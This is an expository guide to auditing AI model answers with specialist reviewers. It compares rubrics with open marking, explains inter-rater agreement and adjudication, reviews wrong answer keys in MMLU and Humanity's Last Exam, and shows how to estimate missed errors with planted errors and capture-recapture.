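Open marking, in which reviewers look for anything that is wrong, takes specialist time for every new answer. The alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria that specialists write before anyone grades the answers. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians helped build it. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a grader records whether the answer meets it. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum available.

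Once physicians have written the rubric, a model can grade answers against it, and developers can reuse it to test as many models as they like. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its grader, which agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

Other fields have followed. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) has 1,100 tasks in law and finance and 19,356 criteria. The 182 professionals who contributed first chose one of six levels for each criterion, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight between −10 and +10. This order was meant to make the weights more consistent. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) lists further collections, including 12,337 criteria for Chinese legal tasks and 15,656 for financial research.

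The two methods can give very different results for the same answer. Suppose a doctor had written a rubric for the paracetamol question, with five criteria worth 20 points in total. The table compares this rubric with open marking that uses MQM's weights of 5 and 1.

| Part of the answer | Rubric | Open marking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct single dose and interval | 4 of 4 | No error |
| Correct daily maximum | 5 of 5 | No error |
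| Warning about other products with paracetamol | 5 of 5 | No error |
| Urgent help for a sudden, severe headache | 4 of 4 | No error |
| Nothing about low body weight or liver disease | 0 of 2 | Overlooked |
| "Mainly by reducing inflammation" | No criterion | Minor error: 1 |
| Waiting for symptoms after an overdose | No criterion | Major error: 5 |
| **Total** | **18 of 20 (90%)** | **6 penalty points** |

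The answer scores 90% on the rubric although it contains advice that could kill someone. The doctor who wrote the criteria was thinking about headaches and didn't expect the answer to discuss overdoses. But marking with the rubric revealed an omission that the open marker overlooked. The answer doesn't mention that some people need a lower dose.

Real rubrics often miss such errors too. For *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took model answers to medical questions and had another model plant a single error in each, leaving the rest unchanged. They then graded both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. On all three benchmarks, the two versions most often got the same score. With ties counted as half, the unaltered answer came out ahead about 60% of the time on HealthBench, when chance would give 50%. The result on a newer version, HealthBench Professional, was little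 better than chance. HealthBench Professional averages about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in the HealthBench sample.

Twelve clinical reviewers read a sample of the pairs, and in 80% of their judgments the planted error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that the rubrics caught least often, though the clinicians had no doubt that they mattered. A rubric writer can foresee that an answer should recommend a certain drug, but can't list every wrong number that might appear beside it. Planted errors may differ from the ones models make naturally, so the percentages could be different in ordinary use, but the rubrics would miss errors for the same reason.

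Adding criteria for known error types helps to some extent. When Farrow and colleagues did this, the grading model caught 91% of the fabricated evidence and 62% of the wrong treatments. It also flagged real studies as fabricated, particularly those published after it was trained.

Checking a rubric's criteria one by one does not reveal which criteria are missing. Independent specialists agreed with the *PRBench* criteria 93.9% of the time, which is good evidence that the criteria are sound but little evidence about errors that no criterion covers. *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice the real problem in a work task, uses a more demanding check. It lists the mistakes that models are likely to make, and treats a rubric as too easy if an answer with those mistakes would still pass the mandatory criteria.

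The wording of the criteria also affects the score. Many criteria in HealthBench Professional require "at least one of the following", so an answer that mentions one item gets full points. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split these into separate criteria and graded the same answers again. Scores fell by as much as 15.9 percentage points on the affected conversations, though the ranking of the six models did not change. The lower scores are not necessarily better, because the physicians may have meant one item to be enough. But readers can't tell from a score alone how much of it depends on the wording.

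It makes sense to begin an audit with open marking, because nobody yet knows which errors to expect. The auditor can then turn the errors reviewers find into rubric criteria with negative points, such as "advises waiting after an overdose", and use the rubric to count those errors in a much larger set of answers. Each new model needs another round of open marking, since it may make errors the rubric doesn't cover.

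### How types and totals can mislead

Error types often overlap. In the NASA and Minnesota taxonomy, hallucinations are both a separate category and a pattern within incorrect answers. The study cites the same wrong symbol in an equation once as an incorrect answer and once as a formatting issue. The microphone-array answer that left out the first test could count as a gap in the timeline or as confusion about the order of events. The full version of MQM, with about 200 subcategories, has the same problem on a larger scale. Popov and colleagues point out that it includes both "Date format" and "Date/time".

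Reviewers resolve these overlaps by habit. One translator in the Google study marked relatively few accuracy errors but often used the label "awkward", which another hardly used. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), agreement between two people marking errors in the longer texts was 0.34 when the passages they marked only had to coincide partly, and 0.20 when the error type also had to match. One model may therefore seem to make more errors of interpretation than another because a different person labelled its answers.

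One remedy is to use fewer error types. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) recommends merging labels that capture the same concept and writing each description so that a reviewer can tell how to apply it. Popov and colleagues reduced MQM to ten types and an "other" category. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a method for evaluating translations, reviewers mark errors as major or minor and give an overall score, without a detailed list of types.

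A tie-breaking rule also makes labels more consistent. Freitag and colleagues told their translators to record only one error when equally severe errors fell on the same words, choosing the one whose category came first in the list. However, accuracy came before fluency, so the totals slightly overrepresent accuracy errors.

Omissions cause a different problem because there are no words to underline. Translators can mark the missing passage in the original text, but an answer to a question has no original. The reviewer can instead mark where the missing content belonged and write out what should be there. To notice an omission, they may need to list what a good answer must contain before they read the answer. Every answer leaves something out, so a practical rule is to record an omission only if including the missing content would change what the reader concludes or does.

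One mistake can show up in several places. After the model misread "BVI" as a boundary value problem, it then discussed the wrong kind of sound source. A reviewer could count this as one error or two. *PRBench* tells its specialists not to repeat a criterion, so that a model doesn't lose points twice for the same mistake. *DoGBench* accepts some overlap because a single documentation failure can cause several related problems.

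In a long argument, marking each step that follows from an error as a separate error can reverse a comparison. Suppose one answer makes a false assumption in its second step and then reasons correctly from it for three more steps. If the reviewer marks all four steps as major errors, the answer gets 20 penalty points. Another answer with three unrelated major errors gets 15 and looks better, although it has three mistakes to fix rather than one.

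To check whether a later error is a consequence of an earlier one, the reviewer can ask whether the later step would still be wrong if the earlier one were corrected. If not, the reviewer should link it to the original error in the record and not count it separately. The severity of the original error should reflect everything that depends on it. A false assumption is major if the conclusion depends on it, even if it takes up only half a sentence, while the same assumption in an aside may be minor.

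## Settling disagreements and correcting faulty answer keys

Two specialists who mark the same answer separately will rarely list the same errors. The auditor needs to know why they differ before deciding who is right, because discussion can settle some disagreements but only hide others.

### Why reviewers disagree

Sometimes reviewers disagree because one of them overlooked something. Suppose two toxicologists check the answer that confused the two kinds of acidosis, and one misses the "non-" in "non-anion gap". That reviewer will agree as soon as the other points it out.

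Reviewers may also disagree because they have read the answer or the question differently. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test built from Taiwanese exams, a program found 27 questions that had appeared in several printings with different official answers, but only two of these were real conflicts. In 14, the question referred to a figure, such as a heart trace, that had changed. In nine, the answers differed only in spacing or punctuation. One question had new options, and another depended on a patient's case printed elsewhere. Reviewers can avoid a lot of arguing by first writing down, in their own words, what they think the disputed claim means.

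A third cause is that reviewers apply different thresholds. Two pharmacologists can agree on how paracetamol works and still differ on whether the false claim that it works "mainly by reducing inflammation" counts as an error in advice to someone with a headache. They disagree about the marking rules, so the auditor should settle it with a rule. For example, the auditor could use the same test for false claims as for omissions, which is whether they would change what the reader concludes or does. Reviewers then have to apply the rule to the answers they have already marked as well.

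Finally, the field may be divided. One philosopher marks as false the principle that people only have duties they can fulfil, and another thinks it is obviously true, though each knows the other's arguments. If they talk for long enough, one of them may give in, but that wouldn't settle the question. The auditor should record the division, with a source for each side, and not count the claim as a model error unless the answer presents it as settled.

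Reviewers can also say "the field is divided" just to end an argument, so the auditor should ask for evidence of the division. Each reviewer should be able to name specialists who hold the opposite view and explain their reasons fairly. If neither can, it is more likely that someone has misread or overlooked something than that the field is divided.

### Cohen's kappa

The usual measure of how well two reviewers agree is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance. In this invented example, reviewers A and B each judge the same 100 claims:

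| | B: error | B: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: error** | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| **A: sound** | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 70 = 85 claims, so the observed agreement is 0.85. But A calls 25% of the claims errors and B calls 20% errors. If their marks had nothing to do with each other, they would still both mark 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of the claims and both pass 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.65. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

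kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.20 / 0.35 ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

When errors are rare, kappa can be low even though the reviewers agree on most claims, because two people who pass nearly every claim will mostly agree whatever they know. Suppose A and B still disagree on 15 claims, split as before, but they agree on only two errors and both pass the other 83 claims. Observed agreement is still 0.85. A now passes 88 claims and B passes 93, so chance agreement rises to 0.12 × 0.07 + 0.88 × 0.93 ≈ 0.83, and kappa falls to about 0.13.

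Kappa can also drop because errors are rarer, even if the reviewers are just as good. Take two reviewers who each find 80% of the errors and wrongly mark 5% of the sound claims, independently of each other. If 30% of the claims contain errors, their kappa will be about 0.59. If 3% do, it will be about 0.24, although their plain agreement rises from 84% to 90%. In the second case most of their marks are false alarms, which rarely fall on the same claim. So it is misleading to compare kappas from texts with very different error rates, or to judge them all by one fixed standard. The auditor should publish the four counts as well. In the first example, they show that A and B both marked only 15 of the 30 claims that at least one of them had marked.

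Perfect agreement wouldn't prove the reviewers right either, because people who learned from the same textbook can repeat the same mistake. Language models do this too. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions whose answers differ between an official text as first published and its later correction, without giving them the documents. On three questions, all five models gave the erroneous version. For example, they all answered that a certain test of plastics in contact with food was not mandatory, but the corrected regulation requires it.

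### A procedure for adjudication

Adjudication turns conflicting judgments into one recorded verdict. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. The reviewers mark the answer separately, and the auditor keeps these first judgments unchanged. Kappa should come from them, not from what the reviewers say after talking.
2. The reviewers exchange written reasons, without names if possible.
3. A reviewer may change a judgment only by writing down what changed it, such as a source or a passage they had missed. Deferring to a senior colleague is not a reason.
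4. If they still disagree, a third specialist who knows the relevant literature reads the claim and both sets of reasons. This person either decides or labels the claim "unresolved" and notes what expertise would settle it.

*HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models make decisions that fit a character, used part of this procedure to check its answer key. Three experts answered 176 questions without seeing the key, and all three chose the official answer on 157 of them. Two of the three chose it on each of the other 19. A fourth expert reviewed those 19 questions and confirmed the official answer to each.

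Hiding the key was a good precaution, but the fourth expert compared the official answer with the alternatives and so knew which one was official. Ideally, an adjudicator would reach a judgment before learning the official answer. A majority vote would have given the same 19 results.

*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, adds a second reviewer to the procedure, with instructions to defend the published answer key. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 612 keys and objected to 136, and 125 of those objections remained after the second review. An auditor can ask a human specialist to do the same. This discourages careless objections, but it won't help if the defender and the objector share a misconception.

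Among the questions on which the leading models had disagreed, 60 objections survived. The auditor had rated 39 of these questions as ambiguous or flawed and 15 as having another equally defensible answer. Only four keys were wrong, and two were outdated. Adjudicators therefore need more verdicts than "right" and "wrong".

Majority vote is quicker, and it works well if the reviewers know about equally much and their mistakes are independent. Three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time will produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. But often only one reviewer knows enough to see a specialized error. Suppose one reviewer knows the literature and finds 90% of a certain kind of error, and the other two each find 30%. If the auditor records an error only when at least two reviewers mark it, the panel will catch about 47%, roughly half of what the first reviewer would find alone.

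*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which describes Humanity's Last Exam, reports several cases in which one reviewer knew of something essential that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. Exchanging reasons passes such knowledge on to the other reviewers, whereas a vote would have discarded it. The lone dissenter can also be wrong, which is another argument for having everyone write their reasons down.

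The auditor should report unresolved claims along with the confirmed errors. If reviewers confirm errors in 20 of 200 claims and cannot resolve another six, the auditor can report an error rate of 10% to 13%. Claims on which the field is divided go into a separate count. These figures do not include errors that every reviewer missed.

### When the specialists who wrote the key are wrong

An answer key is also a set of specialist judgments, and some of them are wrong. The best-studied case is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Fourteen experts re-examined 3,000 of the questions by hand to produce a corrected version, MMLU-Redux. Gema, Leang and colleagues report in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that the error rate varied greatly by subject, and that 57% of the virology questions they analysed contained errors.

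In a preprint of December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used language models to look for more faulty answer keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes the method. Yue and Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and picked out the 69 on which all 12 models gave the same answer but the key differed. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an answer that neither the key nor the models had given. MMLU-Redux had already covered 34 of the wrong keys, so 29 were new.

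One question asked what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase raises spending by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

The 69 questions are not a sample of MMLU, so 63 is a poor basis for estimating how many of its keys are wrong. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 keys among the 5,406 questions, and the 29 new cases bring the total to 114, or about 2%. Others probably remain. All 12 models' answers disagreed with the key in only 34 of the 85 earlier cases, so relying on unanimous disagreement would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

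Other automatic signals also miss many errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compares several with expert labels on 373 MMLU questions. Experts had marked nine of the questions as flawed, and each signal caught between two and four of them. Nine is a tiny number, but the result is consistent with the earlier evidence. Specialists can use models to decide which keys to check first, but not to establish that the rest are sound.

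When every model's answer differs from the key, either the key is wrong or the models have all made the same mistake. A shared mistake is unlikely on MMLU, which is easy for current models, but can be the better explanation on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes medical tests on which eight candidate answers agreed and were still wrong 13% to 22% of the time. On the hardest test, unanimous answers were wrong 79% of the time. The researchers counted errors against answer keys, so faulty keys may account for some of the errors, but they are unlikely to explain a rate as high as 79%.

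Models also make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), a study of questions about images, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% if their errors had been unrelated. A specialist therefore has to decide each case on its merits. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a manual check of three suspicious questions from GPQA Diamond, which found independent evidence against only one answer key. Of the other two questions, one was ambiguous and one listed the same wrong option twice.

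### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is more exposed to faulty keys than most tests because its makers kept only questions that leading models failed. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 30 have a wrong key, and the models can answer 80% of the other 970. The filter removes 776 sound questions and keeps 194. It also keeps nearly all of the 30 faulty ones, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong. The filter alone therefore raises the share of faulty keys from 3% to about 13%.

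Human review didn't fully make up for this. According to the organisers' preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers checked whether a question met the guidelines but did not have to verify the whole solution if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, had students from leading American universities fully solve samples of questions in two rounds. Organisers, students and question authors then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After the release, the organisers also invited the public to report errors and checked every report by hand.

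In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how several independent specialists and an AI agent that searches scientific papers compared the official answers with published research. The exam's organisers responded with their own review, in which several specialists looked at a set of biology, chemistry and health questions.

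Two studies went further. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions intended for use in an experiment and reported the errors to the organisers. *HLE-Verified*, by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), examined the entire exam. The 29% figure in the table comes from The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

| Audit | Questions | Result |
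|---|---|---|
| Organisers, final estimate | Sample from all subjects | Experts disagreed with 15.4% |
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| Organisers, in reply | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | 16 keys incorrect or unphysical |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 kept, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

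These audits varied in what they measured. An answer can contradict a published paper because the paper is wrong, and experts can dispute a correct answer. FutureHouse placed about 20% of the questions in a "nuanced" category, where the verdict depends on interpretation.

The organisers replied that one dissenting expert is not enough, because another may know the source that confirms the answer. They also said that some questions draw on contributors' hands-on research, which is hard to confirm from the literature. They added that some outside reviewers looked for an answer to an open question when the task was to choose the most plausible of the given options.

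Their argument for several reviewers is sound, but requiring reviewers to agree can also overrule a correct objection. The difference between 18% and 25% consists of questions to which some specialist objected without enough support from the others, and some of those specialists may have been right. The appeal to unpublished experience is weaker. It may well explain why a correct answer has no source, but the organisers also describe every solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable", and an answer that outsiders cannot check doesn't meet that description. Even by their lower figure, nearly one in five of these questions is in dispute.

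The audit by Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba is the most thorough. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then decided which questions could stay unchanged. Two teams independently proposed corrections to the questions that needed repair, and the in-house experts chose one version or combined the two. When the experts could not decide, they recorded the source of the uncertainty and the expertise needed to resolve it.

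One corrected question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model accepts the draft if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly below 100%, because graphics chips can produce tiny numerical differences between the two runs. Those differences are real, but the question was about the algorithm, so the corrected answer is exactly 100%. A reviewer with the same practical background as the question's writer might well have approved the original answer.

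Some of the 1,143 revised questions had correct keys, and the revision changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score. The 689 uncertain questions matter more for philosophy. Zhai and colleagues corrected many answers, but they limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where others can independently reproduce a result. Of the humanities and social science answers they had not cleared at the outset, they judged fewer than 30% valid and marked most of the rest uncertain rather than wrong.

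### What a faulty key does to a score

If the key is wrong and the model is right, the test records an error that the model didn't make. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of fallible human marking, and it works for fallible keys too:

r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Here θ is the model's true accuracy and r is its recorded score. The test marks as correct a share s of the model's right answers and a share α of its wrong ones. A perfect model has θ = 1, so it scores s. If 15% of the keys are wrong, it will score 85%.

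Faulty keys distort the list of errors even more than the score. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has 150 wrong keys, and wrong answers never happen to match a wrong key. A model that is right 60% of the time will have 490 recorded errors, of which 90 are correct answers marked wrong. A model that is right 98% of the time will have 167 recorded errors, of which 147 are correct answers marked wrong. As models improve, a growing share of their recorded errors are errors in the key, so a specialist who reviews a strong model's list will mostly find mistakes made by other specialists.

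Correcting the keys can change scores considerably. On the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. Across the text-only exam, average scores rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Models had helped to find the faults and suggest repairs, which may have biased the new answers towards those that models already produce. But experts made the final decisions, and the gains are probably too large for this bias to explain all of them.

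Fixing a faulty test often leaves the ranking of models unchanged. The seven models in Zhai and colleagues' main results kept the same order after the corrections. In *From Small to Large*, removing the 125 disputed questions raised every model's score by two to three points, and the order of the 12 models changed only where two had been tied. A faulty test may therefore be good enough for choosing the better of two models but not for estimating how often either is wrong.

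Scores can also be wrong when the key is right. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* lists grading faults alongside ambiguous questions and wrong keys. A grading program may reject "4.00" because the key has "4". When the key is wrong, a model that makes the same mistake gets credit for it. If someone had written a key for the food plastics question from the uncorrected regulation, all five models would have scored full marks.

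Checking only the questions on which models and the key disagree will miss those where both give the same wrong answer, and the corrected test will overstate the models' accuracy. A random sample of the questions on which they agree needs checking too. The audit in *From Small to Large* included 60 questions that all 12 models had answered in line with the key, mixed in with the others so that the auditor could not tell them apart.

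Revising a test can introduce new errors, which later tests can copy. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, increased the number of options from four to ten, using a model to write the extra wrong ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces one resulting error. The correct length in a mathematics question was 209.1 metres, but after the conversion the key gave 198.7. JudgeBench, a later test, reused the question with its wrong key and offered a choice between two responses, 198.7 and 202.7, both wrong.

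An auditor who corrects a key should record the old answer, the new answer, the reason for the change and the date. Every model should then be rescored on the same version, because scores on different versions can't be compared directly. Humanity's Last Exam already has several versions. FutureHouse released a vetted chemistry and biology subset, Zhai and colleagues published a revised exam, and the organisers have announced HLE-Rolling, which they plan to update regularly.

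## Estimating the error rate, including the errors reviewers missed

Adjudication covers only the errors that somebody has marked. Experiments on medical journals suggest that there can be many others that every reviewer missed.

### What journal reviewers miss

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, was about to publish, put eight weaknesses into it and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Nobody spotted more than five, and 16% didn't spot any, according to an editorial in the BMJ. The researchers were testing whether reviewers find more weaknesses when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made any difference.

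*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial in which 607 BMJ reviewers were given three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor planted errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%.

The trial also tested training. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop and another received a self-study package. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that on the second paper the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors, the self-study group 3.14 and untrained reviewers 2.13. On the third paper, some six months later, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane's *What are the benefits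 of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a review of ten trials, gives 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without. But those figures come from a single trial and match the results for the third paper here, so they are probably the same data rather than independent confirmation.

Language models are now an option for this work, alongside human reviewers. In an October 2026 comparison, they found 53% to 99% of such errors, according to Slava Gomenyuk's report (2026) in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*.

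The 30% probably understates what a specialist would find in an audit. Journal reviewers advise on whether to publish, which doesn't require a complete list of faults, and Schroter and colleagues suspect that some stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed that the randomisation was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. The reviewers were also unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study. Some discovered through a literature search that the papers came from published articles, and either assumed that the work must be good or looked harder for errors added on purpose.

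Auditors avoid the first of these problems by asking for a verdict on every claim. But there is no standard detection rate they can use, so they have to measure the rate in each audit.

### Planting errors in an audit

Suppose two specialists, A and B, separately check the same 120 answers. Adjudication confirms 30 of the errors A reported and 24 of the errors B reported. Both specialists found 18 of these, so together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors. We want to estimate how many errors they both missed.

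One way to estimate how many errors the reviewers missed is to mix in 20 extra answers, each with one planted error. If A and B together catch 15 of the 20, their detection rate is 75%. If the natural errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, the 36 they found are 75% of the total. The total is then 36 / 0.75 = 48, and they missed 12.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. Catching 15 of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate from 53% to 89%, which puts the total number of errors between about 41 and 68. Planting more errors would narrow the range, but each one takes specialist time. The auditor also has to remove the planted answers before calculating the model's error rate.

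A bigger worry is that planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in research manuscripts, in one type by changing a number near the start so that it contradicted the results, for example from a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold. Anyone can find such an error by comparing two passages. An auditor who planted only contradictions would measure a high detection rate and learn little about specialist errors. A planted error can also be harder to find than a natural one, for instance if it is a tiny change to a number that no reader would have reason to question.

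The detection rate also depends on the kind of error. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), an AI reviewing tool called Reviewer3 caught 35.4% of the planted errors about experiments but only 10.0% of those in reasoning. An average over all types would mostly reflect how many of each type the researchers planted. An auditor of philosophical arguments should therefore plant contested premises and misdescribed positions, and report the detection rate for each separately.

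The most realistic planted errors are ones that somebody really made. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers collected mistakes that people had made while writing software requirements documents or discovered later in development, and put 15 to 29 of them back into each document. An auditor can do the same with confirmed errors from a previous audit. If a model makes an error in one answer to a question but not in another, the auditor can copy the error, in the model's own words, into the sound answer.

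### Estimating missed errors from the overlap

The second method, capture-recapture, needs no planted errors. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If most of the second batch already have marks, there can't be many animals they haven't caught.

The mathematician George Pólya applied the idea to two proofreaders in the 1970s, and Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out the argument. Let N be the unknown number of errors. A finds a share p of them and B a share q, so A finds about pN errors and B about qN. If they work independently, both find about pqN. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third leaves N:

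N ≈ (A's errors × B's errors) / shared errors = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Reviewer A found 18 of the 24 errors that reviewer B found, or 75%. If A found the same share of all errors, then the 30 errors A found are 75% of the total, which is 40.

| | B found it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A found it** | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| **A missed it** | 6 | 4 (estimated) | 10 |
| **Total** | 24 | 16 | 40 |

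The number in the fourth cell is 12 × 6 / 18 = 4, so A and B together appear to have found 36 of 40 errors, or 90%. Even if they were independent, chance alone would give the total a 95% range from about 36, the number already found, to 45.

Software engineers have used this method since 1992 to decide whether a document needs another inspection. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated thousands of inspections of a document with 30 defects and compared six versions of the calculation. They recommend the one by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which corrects a bias in small samples:

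N ≈ (A's errors + 1) × (B's errors + 1) / (shared errors + 1) − 1

Chapman's formula gives 31 × 25 / 19 − 1 ≈ 39.8 here, so the correction hardly matters. It matters more when the overlap is small. If A finds five errors, B finds four and they share none, the simple formula divides by zero, while Chapman's gives 29. An estimate based on no overlap is best treated as a warning that the reviewers may have missed many errors.

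El-Emam and Laitenberger point out that a wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. Inspectors who find 20 of 30 defects have found 67%. If they estimate the total at 24, they will believe they found 83%. A company that requires at least 57%, the average for software inspections in an earlier literature review, makes the right decision either way. But a company that requires 70% would skip another inspection it needed. In an audit, an estimate that is too low may similarly lead the auditor to decide that a third reviewer isn't necessary.

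### Why the estimate is usually too low

The calculation assumes that A is no more likely to find an error that B found than one that B missed. Specialists with the same training break that assumption because they notice and overlook the same things.

Suppose the 120 answers contain 60 errors, and 20 of them are premises that everyone trained in A and B's tradition takes for granted, so neither reviewer can see them. Of the other 40, A finds 30 and B finds 24, and they share 18. The counts are the same as before and the estimate is still 40, but the reviewers have missed 24 errors rather than 4. Neither the counts nor kappa would reveal this.

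A shared blind spot can make the estimate too low even if it is only partial, meaning that some errors are harder for both reviewers to find than others. Suppose there are 20 easy errors that each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding and 20 hard ones that each has a 30% chance of finding. Each reviewer finds about 18 + 6 = 24 errors. Their findings overlap on about 16.2 easy errors and 1.8 hard ones, or 18 in all. The estimate is then 24 × 24 / 18 = 32, when the true number is 40, even though the reviewers work independently on every error.

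In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also concluded that capture-recapture underestimates the remaining faults in software because its assumptions don't fully hold in practice. They propose raising the estimate by a factor based on experience. An auditor would need several audits with a known number of errors to set that factor reliably, so choosing reviewers from different schools is more practical.

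The estimate can also be pushed up if A concentrates on citations and B on reasoning, because they will find few of the same errors however thorough they are. Takamatsu and colleagues had this problem when they collected citations in mathematics textbooks with two programs, one searching for labels and the other for names. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, largely because an author who uses one doesn't need the other. In an audit, both reviewers should therefore check everything.

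False alarms also inflate the estimate, because they add to each reviewer's count but rarely to the overlap. If A and B had each also marked six sound passages and nobody had removed them, the calculation would be 36 × 30 / 18 = 60. Takamatsu and colleagues show the size of this effect on a very large computer-checked proof, for which they had a complete list of where each part used another. They compared the list with a text search whose hits were correct 81.8% of the time. Capture-recapture gave 1.22 times the true number, which is 1 / 0.818. Simple algebra guarantees this result when one of the two lists is complete.

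Mistakes in matching have a similar effect. Two reviewers may describe one error so differently that the auditor counts it twice. If the auditor failed to match three of the 18 shared errors, the estimate would rise from 40 to 30 × 24 / 15 = 48. The auditor therefore has to finish adjudication before calculating the estimate.

Careful adjudication and matching remove most of what pushes the estimate up, but the reviewers' shared blind spots still push it down, so it is reasonable to read the 40 as "probably at least 40". The planted errors gave an estimate of 48, which fits that reading, although 20 planted errors are too few to prove much.

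### From a number of errors to an error rate

People who use a model usually want to know how often its answers are wrong. The total number of errors doesn't measure this, because some answers contain several errors and some errors are trivial. Suppose that 24 of the 120 answers in the invented audit contain at least one serious error. (B also found 24 errors, but this is a coincidence.) The rate is then 24 / 120 = 20%.

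A different random sample of 120 answers would have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval shows how much. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of answers and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the audit, this is (0.216 ± 0.073) / 1.032, or about 14% to 28%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same result here, but it fails for low rates. With no errors, for example, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

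An audit that finds no errors can only set an upper limit on the error rate. If a model makes a serious error in a share r of its answers, the chance that 50 randomly chosen answers contain none is (1 − r)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when r is 5.8%, so after 50 answers with no serious errors, the auditor can only say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives approximately the same limit.

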